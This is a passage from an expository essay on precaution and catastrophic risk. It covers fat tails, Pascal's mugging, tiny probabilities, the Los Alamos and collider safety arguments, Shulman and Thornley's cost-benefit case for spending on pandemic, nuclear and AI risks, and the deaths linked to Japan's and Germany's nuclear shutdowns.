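Another of Nordhaus's objections applies to any catastrophe. The dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be but does not include a policy. If no available policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they are equally likely under every option and should not affect the choice.

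Nordhaus distinguishes strong from weak *tail dominance* with the example of an earthquake building code. Officials might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then 1,000, then 10,000. Under strong dominance, each step would push buildings further from the fault, and no distance would ever be enough. Under weak dominance, the rare earthquakes still matter a great deal, but the required distance eventually levels off. If extinction counts as a finite loss, catastrophes can show at most weak dominance. Weitzman (2011) was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the mathematics, and those ideas survive Nordhaus's criticism. An analysis that covers only the likely outcomes can still miss most of the expected loss.

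### The value of a tiny reduction in risk

A finite sum can also give a startling answer. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save

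10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a policy that was certain to save a million. Settling other planets would make the number much larger. In an earlier paper, Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. Few precautionary principles would ask for that much patience.

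The conclusion depends on counting every possible future life equally, which many philosophers reject. It also requires knowing that a policy lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸. A policy might just as easily raise it by that amount through some side effect, and no study could detect the difference.

However, one person's contribution to reducing a risk can be tiny even when the risk is serious. If the chance of extinction is 1% and a million people together halve it, each person lowers it by an average of five in a billion. A government that acts for the whole population can consider the combined reduction of half a percentage point. The estimates in the tournament and in Ord's book mostly put extinction by AI or nuclear war well within the range of probabilities that people insure against, so a government can act on them without basing its decisions on almost impossible events.

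### Pascal's mugging and the step-by-step dilemma

Expected value seems to recommend acting on almost impossible events in a case that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named *Pascal's mugging*. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to give him an enormous reward the next day. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that this is true, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value as long as the promised reward is worth more than a quadrillion times as much as the wallet. Letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes outweigh everything else is called *fanaticism*.

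Phillips-Robins thinks that realistic probabilities usually prevent fanaticism, because a more extravagant claim is also less believable. Suppose experience suggests that the effects of policies like this one are normally distributed around zero, with a typical size of 10 lives. An advocate estimates that a new policy would save N lives, and the typical error in the estimate is as large as N itself. The standard formula for combining the two gives an expected effect of

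N × 100 / (100 + N²)

lives. If the advocate claims 10 lives, we should expect 5. If he claims 1,000, we should expect only 0.1. The formula assumes, however, that very large effects are extremely rare. If the effects have a fat tail, a large claim keeps more of its credibility, and catastrophes are where we would expect fat tails. So this is a good answer to a mugger, but a weaker one to a biologist who warns about a pandemic.

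Even someone who finds fanaticism absurd has trouble avoiding it. Phillips-Robins describes a choice between saving one life for certain and a 99.999% chance of saving a million. The second is clearly better. If the chance of success is reduced by the same small factor again and the number of lives is increased enough, the new option looks better still. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble must be better than saving one life for certain.

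*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, proves that every theory has one of three uncomfortable results. Under a fanatical theory, the last gamble is worth taking. Under a *timid* theory, at least one step is not worth taking, even though refusing it means passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under an *intransitive* theory, every step is an improvement but the end is not better than the beginning, so people have no consistent ranking of their options.

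Limiting how good or bad an outcome can be leads to timidity. With gains, timidity looks like caution, but with losses it can have the opposite effect. Suppose a disaster that kills most of humanity is so close to the bottom of the scale that extinction counts as less than 0.1% worse. Someone using this scale would choose a risk of extinction over a risk of that disaster if the extinction risk were lower by one part in a thousand. A lower limit on value prevents infinite sums, but if it is badly placed, the scale barely distinguishes a global catastrophe from an existential one.

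The trilemma applies to every theory, so avoiding fanaticism is not by itself a reason to replace expected value with a precautionary rule. A precautionary rule that prohibits any action with even a tiny chance of disaster is fanatical about losses.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

An old proposal is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 because that was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men normally ignore. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has in some circumstances allowed agencies to round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero.

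This solves the mugger problem, but any particular threshold is hard to defend. Under Buffon's, a government could ignore extinction by a natural pandemic, which the tournament's superforecasters put at 0.0018%, but would have to consider extinction by nuclear weapons, which they put at 0.074%. An exact threshold also causes the sudden jumps that Stefánsson found in the lexical rule. Weitzman complains that climate modellers choose the cutoff in their models, and that this choice can determine the result.

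The rule's result also depends on how people describe a danger. A 1% chance of disaster may consist of 1,000 separate chains of events, each with a probability of 0.001%. Someone who applies the rule to each chain separately ignores all of them. Repeated risks cause the same problem as they did for Taleb's threshold, because an official can ignore each one while the total risk grows.

To avoid these mistakes, officials would have to add up related risks before comparing them with the threshold, and no obvious rule determines which risks are related. They would also have to use ignored risks to break ties. Otherwise, they would be indifferent between two otherwise equal options when only one might end the world. With these changes, ignoring tiny probabilities is a reasonable way to save effort. But it excludes unlikely catastrophes as well as unlikely benefits, so it cannot serve as a general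 argument for precaution.

### Precaution without infinity

Rendall argues that the case for precaution against catastrophe does not depend on infinite losses or tiny probabilities. He reads Weitzman as claiming that a catastrophe would be bad enough for a small chance of it to dominate a decision, not that it would be infinitely bad. If the loss is finite, probabilities still matter, so the greater danger from high emissions in Manson's example is a reason to cut them.

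Rendall also criticises the habit of deciding which theory is most likely to be true and then acting as if it were certain. His example is a homeowner with two advisers. One puts the chance of a fire this year at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000. The homeowner thinks the first adviser has a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. Insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 to her after a fire, so its expected value is

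0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $500 = $230

and she should buy it. If she had acted only on the adviser she found more convincing, she would have compared $50 with $200 and gone without.

The same reasoning applies when experts disagree about AI or pandemics. An official who gives some credence to both a pessimistic and an optimistic forecast should weight both, and when the possible loss is very large, the pessimistic forecast will often determine the decision. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and it leads to more caution than following the most popular theory would. But it only works if the homeowner's 40% has some basis. If the figure were 30%, the insurance would be worth $185, and she should not buy it.

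### When the argument itself may be wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion or less. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, explains why such a figure can be misleading even when the scientists are competent. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

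The scientists have calculated only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. The argument might rest on a false theory, a model that leaves something out, or a mistake in the arithmetic.

Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is unsound then adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times more than the calculated figure. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total, but checking the argument or finding an independent one could reduce it a lot. If two independent arguments each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be one in a million.

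The weak point in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, and most projects would be safe even if the paper defending them contained an error. The failed argument doesn't supply this probability, so people have to estimate it from background knowledge about similar activities. Someone who chooses a high figure can make anything look dangerous. The formula can also lower an estimate. If an argument that implies a 50% chance of disaster is 80% likely to be sound, and the chance would otherwise be 1%, the overall chance is about 40%. Doubt about an argument moves an extreme estimate towards what we would have believed without the argument, so it raises only very low estimates.

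### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb faced a problem of this kind. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen, which could spread around the planet. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it and die out. A Los Alamos report of 1946 reached the same conclusion, even with assumptions deliberately chosen to favour such a reaction. It still called more work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

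Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, reportedly said he would have stopped it if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that anyone had worked out such a probability, since the calculation showed that ignition was impossible. Rendall thinks it was reasonable to take even so small a chance into account.

The chance of ignition if Bethe's argument was sound, P(X|A), was essentially zero, so essentially all the risk came from the possibility of a mistake. If the chance of a serious mistake was 1 in 100, the chance of ignition given such a mistake had to be less than 3 in 10,000 to stay below Compton's limit. Bethe's margin of safety might have justified that figure, but the original calculation could not.

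Excellent physicists have left an important reaction out of a model and found out only from the explosion. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo and expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. It reached 15 because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. This mistake doesn't show that the atmosphere was ever in danger, since the calculation about the atmosphere concerned different reactions.

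### Particle colliders and the price of extinction

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of quarks that could convert the Earth into a small, extremely dense sphere. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One group concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, which implies a risk of at most 1 in 50 million over ten years of operation.

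Physicist Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that this limit sounds less reassuring as an expected loss. With 6 billion people alive, it allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and a laboratory that expected to kill 120 members of the public would not get permission. The true risk may have been far lower than the limit, though.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried to apply cost–benefit analysis to such dangers in *Catastrophe* (2004). Phillips-Robins reports that his minimum estimate for the cost of extinction was $600 trillion. That is a little under $100,000 for each person then alive, which is very low by the usual standards of government agencies. The results below are simple multiplications using Posner's minimum and Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. The second row also assumes a 1-in-1,000 chance that the safety argument was unsound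 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster if it was.

| Chance of disaster over ten years | Expected loss at $600 trillion | Expected loss at 10¹⁶ lives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 million (the physicists' limit) | $12 million | 200 million lives |
| 12 in 100 million (allowing for an unsound argument) | $72 million | 1.2 billion lives |

At Posner's minimum valuation, the expected loss is modest compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent building the collider, and good physics might justify it, but no plausible discovery about quarks would justify the expected loss at Bostrom's valuation. The choice between the two valuations matters much more than allowing for error, which multiplies the risk by six.

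Banning colliders because of the last column would be rash. The 1-in-10,000 chance is invented, and cosmic rays were only one of the reasons for thinking the machine safe. Physicists also had theoretical grounds for doubting that dangerous strangelets could form or survive. But the table does suggest asking for a second safety argument, one that shares no assumptions with the first, before a project like this goes ahead. That would reduce the risk under either valuation and cost very little compared with the collider.

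### Where the failures leave precaution

Fat tails and doubtful arguments both support precaution, because they mean a standard estimate understates the probability of the worst outcomes. They matter most when the damage has no obvious limit and the case for safety rests on a single model. An expected-value reasoner can account for them by using a wider distribution and adding a term for error, so they are reasons to correct the calculation before relying on it.

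The infinity in Weitzman's calculation comes from levels of consumption at which nobody would be alive. Astronomical payoffs are a different problem, because a tiny chance of one can be used to defend a dangerous technology as easily as to condemn it. When a result depends mostly on a consumption floor or a population figure that nobody can check, officials shouldn't take it literally. Phillips-Robins recommends that they also require a plausible case in words for any policy whose numbers depend on a small chance of an enormous effect.

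Rendall goes further and suggests that a simple rule may serve better than a new calculation each time. The rule, from the philosopher Hans Jonas, gives well-grounded fears of an apocalyptic disaster priority over equally well-grounded hopes. Rendall defends it as a way of maximising expected value in practice, not as an alternative to it, because people who calculate case by case may take gambles that risk such a disaster too lightly. He would restrict the rule to a few dangers with a well-understood cause, such as runaway climate change and nuclear war. For most other actions, he says, we have no more reason to fear acting than to fear holding back.

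## How much caution does ordinary cost–benefit analysis already recommend?

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether a crash barrier or an air-quality rule is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They conclude that standard cost–benefit analysis is enough to show that the United States spends far too little on preventing these disasters. If they are right, a government can justify spending much more on prevention without a precautionary principle.

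### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the *value of a statistical life* is $10 million. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price at which anyone would agree to die.

Economists estimate the figure by asking people directly or by watching what they do, such as how much they pay for bicycle helmets. US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

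### From a small reduction in risk to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people over the next decade, a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

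The 17% is rough even if Ord's estimates are right. His figures for AI and pandemics cover existential catastrophes, which need not kill billions of people, and exclude pandemics that kill billions but allow civilisation to recover.

The authors then describe a ten-year package of precautions. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. The United States would also take its long-range missiles off hair-trigger alert and fund research on AI safety. Biological defences would cost about $300 billion, and nuclear and AI measures up to $10 billion each. These items total about $320 billion, and the authors allow for $400 billion.

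They assume that the package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit in four steps:

1. Each American's chance of dying falls by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
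4. Agencies count future benefits for less than present ones, and a discount rate of 7% a year over ten years reduces the total to $646 billion.

That is about $1,960 for each American, at a cost of about $1,210 each. Most of the assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the package. The authors use the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate, and they ignore foreigners and smaller disasters. Their best guess is that the package would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Combining that reduction with a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate gives a benefit of about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

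The 17% figure doesn't appear in the four steps. It only helps make the 0.1-point reduction believable, because a package that achieved that reduction would remove about one-eighteenth of the decade's risk.

### If the risk or the effect is a hundred times smaller

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on that reduction. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, each life is worth $10 million, and there is no discounting. Reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points is then worth

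0.001 × 330 million × $10 million = $3.3 trillion

If the policy is only a hundredth as effective, it is worth $33 billion. The table compares this with Shulman and Thornley's assumptions.

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Simple calculation | Cautious assumptions ($7 million a life, 7% discount rate) | Favourable assumptions ($11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $16.5 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $8 trillion |
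| 0.1 points | $3.3 trillion | $646 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 0.001 points | $33 billion | $6.5 billion | $16 billion |

A $400 billion package passes easily in the first two rows and fails badly in the third. It breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points under the cautious assumptions and 0.025 under the favourable ones.

The result is just as sensitive to the risk itself. If the chance of catastrophe this decade were 0.0185% instead of 1.85%, removing it would be worth about $120 billion on the cautious assumptions and $300 billion on the favourable ones. A package costing $400 billion could not then pay for itself by preventing global catastrophes, though some of its parts still might. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

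The case for preparing against pandemics rests on less uncertain figures. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than their biological measures would cost. Pandemics of this size have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent one in five to achieve that reduction. Whether they would is still a judgement, but people can at least test it against past outbreaks. The money would be well spent even if no pandemic ever threatened civilisation.

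### Why the calculation leaves out distant generations

Bostrom's argument about 10¹⁶ future lives is *longtermist*, meaning that it gives great weight to how the distant future goes. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think governments can't base policy on it. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens for minuscule reductions in the risk, and most voters would reject that.

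They also think it is unnecessary. About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people who were already alive in 2025. Counting only those people reduces the benefit from $646 billion to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

More surprisingly, they claim that a policy based on cost–benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one. Their main reason is that further precautions have diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Research safety measures that halve the first probability reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network has already halved the second probability, the same measures reduce the risk by only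 a quarter of a point.

This claim is weaker than the rest of the argument because the authors don't estimate how much the expensive measures would achieve. One such measure is slowing down dangerous technologies by paying researchers to do other things. Slowing the technology may be the most important precaution for someone who doubts that safety research will succeed.

Ordinary cost–benefit analysis also leaves a gap for goods such as refuges, from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because refuges would save only a small share of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. At $5 a year per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

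### What waiting is worth

A government can sometimes put off a decision until it knows more, and the value of keeping the choice open until then is called *option value*. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that analysts who overlook the possibility of waiting will favour irreversible projects too often.

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 100, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 500. Nobody can recall it after its release. Releasing it now has an expected value of

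0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

which is better than refusing it. But suppose a year's research would show for certain whether it is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the gain to 90. The government would then release it only if it was safe, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 90 = 81

An expected-value reasoner would refuse the technology only if the chance of danger was above about 17% without the research, but would hold it back at anything above about 2% if the research was available. The availability of research makes her much more cautious, even though she gives the worst case no special weight.

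The argument depends on the harm being irreversible. If the government could withdraw a dangerous technology after a year and lose only 50, releasing it now would be worth 85, and waiting would be a mistake. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before a drug reaches them. If waiting reduced the gain from 100 to 40, waiting would be worth only 36, and the government should release the technology now.

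When the choice is how much to do rather than whether to do it, the prospect of learning may even favour less caution now. Someone who expects to know more later expects to adjust her plans, so the future looks safer and she has less reason to hold back today. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a good whose use may cause future damage, while research gradually reveals how serious the damage will be. They find that the prospect of this research leads to earlier prevention only if people's *prudence* (how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save for it) is more than twice their absolute risk aversion.

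With the utility function that Weitzman used, prudence is (η + 1)/C and absolute risk aversion is η/C, where C is consumption. The condition is therefore

η + 1 > 2η, or η < 1

Weitzman set η at 2, so the condition fails on his assumptions. Irreversibility still favours caution, and either effect may be larger. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty has only a weak economic basis. Option value is a strong reason for some delays, but an analyst has to show that it applies to the delay in question.

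### Several catastrophes at once

Even if analysts value every danger correctly, approving each worthwhile precaution separately can produce a bad policy. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) demonstrates this with two disasters that will certainly happen at a future date unless people pay to avert them. Each disaster would halve consumption, and η is again 2.

People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert one disaster, both today and at the future date. They would give up only 60% to avert both, because every further sacrifice hurts more as they become poorer. Now suppose that averting each disaster costs 35%. Each project passes a cost–benefit test on its own, since 40% is more than 35%. But welfare on the authors' scale is −5 if people avert neither disaster, −4.73 if they avert both and −4.62 if they avert just one. The best policy is to accept one of the disasters.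 After giving up 40% for the first, people would pay at most

(0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 33%

of what they have left to avert the second, which is less than it costs.

Studying a single danger in isolation can also lead to too little caution. If only one of the disasters threatened, people would pay just 33% to avert it. They would pay more if the other disaster were also coming, because they would expect to be poorer and each remaining unit of consumption would matter more to them. It is also not always right to deal with the most serious danger first. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, people face three dangers. If they can avert only one, the first is the best choice, but the best policy overall is to avert the other two.

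These effects matter only when the costs are a large share of the economy or when there are very many smaller projects. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost little more than 0.1% of US output over the decade, so the objection doesn't apply to it, but it might apply to replacing fossil fuels or giving up a major technology. A precautionary rule that officials apply to one threat at a time has the same weakness, and if the rule ignores cost, nothing in it limits the total sacrifice.

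### Uncertain effects and no agreed price

Shulman and Thornley's calculation depends most on the 0.1-point reduction, and they have no data for it. They ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match everything we know about our own, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their nuclear measures.

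Other work in this field has similar problems. Most studies rely on heavy assumptions, simulations or expert opinion, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025). The paper's own model estimates the benefit of halving all non-natural risks over the next century. It counts benefits on a scale of a million years and starts with a discount rate of zero. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a benefit of $1,000 in a century is worth little more than $1 today. The rate matters much less over the ten years that Shulman and Thornley consider, where lowering it from 7% to 3% raises the benefit by just under half.

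There is also no agreed price for extinction. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to $3.3 quadrillion, which is roughly a hundred times what the country produces in a year and more than anyone could pay. Posner's minimum for everyone on Earth is $600 trillion, less than a fifth of the figure for Americans alone. Neither figure includes people not yet born.

This is less of a problem for small reductions in risk. Reducing each American's chance of death by 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade is the sort of change for which people's choices do reveal a price. But other official prices give a smaller benefit. Health economists often value treatments by the years of healthy life they add. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit of a 0.1-point reduction at $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, an older threshold they consider outdated, the benefit would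 be about half that. The package as a whole would then fail the cost–benefit test, though they believe many of its individual measures would still pass.

### Who chooses the numbers?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that expected-value calculations can hide value judgements, because someone has to decide what counts as a loss and how much it matters. They worry that one group's moral preferences can then be "made to appear objective by numbers". Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of the field's funding. Many of the best-known researchers also hope for a technologically advanced future in space, a hope that Cremer and Kemp think few people share.

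Ord considers AI the largest existential risk, but his policy recommendations support research into safe advanced AI, not delaying or stopping its development. Someone with lower hopes for the technology could accept his 10% estimate of that risk and still prefer to stop, because they would expect to lose less by stopping.

Shulman and Thornley avoid part of this criticism. They take the value of a life from the choices of ordinary workers and leave out distant generations. They also want longtermists to commit politically to cost–benefit analysis, partly out of respect for their fellow citizens' preferences. But their probabilities still come largely from the group that Cremer and Kemp criticise, and Shulman and Thornley made their own estimate of how well prevention works.

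The criticism also applies to precautionary rules, because someone has to decide which worst cases are credible. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments can use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers. In their view, the threat of nuclear war has already made the United States more secretive and less democratic; for instance, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. They want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly, and a much wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking.

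### A written case beside the numbers

The written argument that Phillips-Robins recommends would also make officials explain their reasoning. For a pathogen-monitoring network, they might describe how an early warning would reach hospitals and what doctors could do with it. Critics can dispute that explanation more easily than a bare figure of 0.1 points. Phillips-Robins hopes the requirement will make officials consult outside experts more closely and give Congress and the public more influence. It would not guarantee the broad participation that Cremer and Kemp want, because the same officials would write both the numerical estimate and the argument.

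He proposes amending Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to prevent two mistakes. An agency might approve something risky without considering the chance of catastrophe, or reject a sensible precaution because nobody can justify the figures precisely enough. He would also have the president order agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work.

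In November 2023, after he wrote, OMB replaced the 2003 Circular with a new version (OMB 2023). ExecutiveGov lists changes to discounting, the geographical scope of the analysis and the treatment of effects without a price, all of which matter for global catastrophes. But according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB withdrew the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one.

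The 2003 Circular has no separate guidance on catastrophic or existential risk, which is why Phillips-Robins wanted to amend it. Some of its general advice is still relevant to these risks. It tells agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7%, to carry out a formal analysis of uncertainty for the most expensive rules, and to consider break-even analysis when they can't quantify an important effect. It also allows them to count option value, the benefit of delaying a decision while they learn more, as long as they consider the harm that delay might do.

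The Circular applies only to regulations, so an agency doesn't have to follow it when deciding whether to fund research on dangerous pathogens or how to store nuclear weapons safely. Most of Shulman and Thornley's package is public spending, so the Circular wouldn't require anyone in government to do their calculation.

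## What should precaution say when every option carries a danger?

Cost–benefit analysis counts the harm a precaution does as well as the harm it prevents. A strong precautionary principle has no obvious way of doing this, and Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that it therefore cannot guide anyone. The version he criticises requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. The risk needs only a little scientific plausibility. Since almost any regulation also creates a possible risk to somebody, the principle forbids the same regulation it requires. Anyone who applies it consistently has to reject every option, including doing nothing.

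### How a precaution can do harm

A regulation can deprive people of something that would have protected them. Sachs cited the approval of new medicines as a working example of strong precaution. Sunstein uses the same example against strong precaution, because long testing keeps bad drugs off the market but also delays good ones. He makes a similar point about genetically modified food, which may be cheaper and healthier (Golden Rice is the best-known dispute). Others have argued that people might die because AI was delayed.

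A ban can also push people towards a substitute that has its own dangers. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. The US Environmental Protection Agency worried that a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water would make local supplies so expensive that people would switch to private wells, which are often badly contaminated.

Regulation also costs money, which may lead to deaths because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs, though he does not endorse any of them and the link is disputed. The proposed arsenic limit would have cost about $200 million a year, which on these estimates would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. The limit might have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six, so it could have done much more good than harm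 or much more harm than good. A cost–benefit analyst can try to work out which is more likely, but someone who follows the strong principle has to reject both the old limit and the proposed one, since either might plausibly kill people.

### Why the principle seems to give advice

Even if the principle forbids everything, many people find it helpful. Sunstein's explanation is that they notice only some of the dangers in a situation. People worry more about dangers that come easily to mind (the *availability heuristic*), so air travel frightens them more than heat waves do. They also dislike losses more than they like equal gains (*loss aversion*), so the harm a new technology might do seems worse to them than missing its benefits. Many also assume that nature is benign, and distrust human interventions even where nature is the greater threat.

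Sunstein adds that people often focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, many people took precautions out of proportion to the danger, and some of these, such as extra driving, probably increased their risk. People also tend to consider one problem at a time, so they miss the effects that solving it has elsewhere.

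According to Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, the legal scholar David Dana and other defenders of precaution reply that the principle corrects people's mistakes about probability. Sunstein accepts that officials can be short-sighted and that many people are too optimistic about their own risks. But he points out that the people who would have benefited from a banned technology are easy to neglect too.

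These biases can make people either overestimate or underestimate a danger. Availability bias makes people exaggerate a danger they have just seen on the news and underrate one that nobody has ever seen, such as human extinction. Explaining why people favour a precaution can't show whether it is excessive, because that requires measuring its effects.

### Deaths after the closure of nuclear power stations

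After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan stopped all its nuclear power stations and replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, which raised the price of electricity. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimate how much the higher prices reduced people's energy use, and how much this increased deaths in very cold weather. They conclude that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did. The study later appeared in a health economics journal as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021).

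Radiation from Fukushima killed very few people, if any. Most of the deaths associated with the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. The government stopped the reactors after the accident had already happened, so judging the shutdown requires comparing the deaths it caused with the deaths from future accidents that it might have prevented.

Germany closed ten of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied the effects using hourly data on the country's electricity supply and a machine-learning model that predicted each power station's hourly output with and without the closures. They estimated that coal output would have been lower if the reactors had stayed open. Comparing the years before and after would have been misleading, because coal output stayed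 roughly constant while Germany rapidly built wind and solar power. The difference is easier to attribute to the closures because they were a political response to Fukushima, not to any change in the German industry.

The economists put the cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at $12 billion a year, including $8.7 billion from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* also reports a rise of about 12% in local air pollution. The $8.7 billion works out to about $8 million per death, which is similar to the values of a statistical life that US agencies use.

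Later estimates vary widely. The published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025), attributes 5,800 deaths to the closures. If that total covers the twelve years from 2011 to 2023, it comes to just under 500 a year, less than half the earlier figure. The campaign group WePlanet gives much higher totals in two editions of *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, with 24,000 deaths in one (2025) and 19,200 in the other.

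Much of the disagreement is probably about what replaced the lost nuclear power. WePlanet assumed that 98% of the replacement was coal when it calculated its figure of 19,200. The same edition attributes 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the closures, while Pineda and his co-authors estimate 230 million. Jarvis and his co-authors found that electricity trade with other countries replaced part of the lost power.

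None of these figures includes the accidents that the closures may have prevented. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) acknowledges that this benefit is hard to measure. If a severe accident would cost €500 billion, closures costing €3 billion to €8 billion a year would break even only if they prevented one every 60 to 170 years. If an accident would cost ten times as much, preventing one every 600 to 1,700 years would be enough. The published study concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. That seems right unless the worst accidents are far more expensive than people expect.

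Even so, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that this is partly because people remember Chernobyl, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power station. Sunstein's account of availability would predict this pattern.

### Asking a remedy to pass its own test

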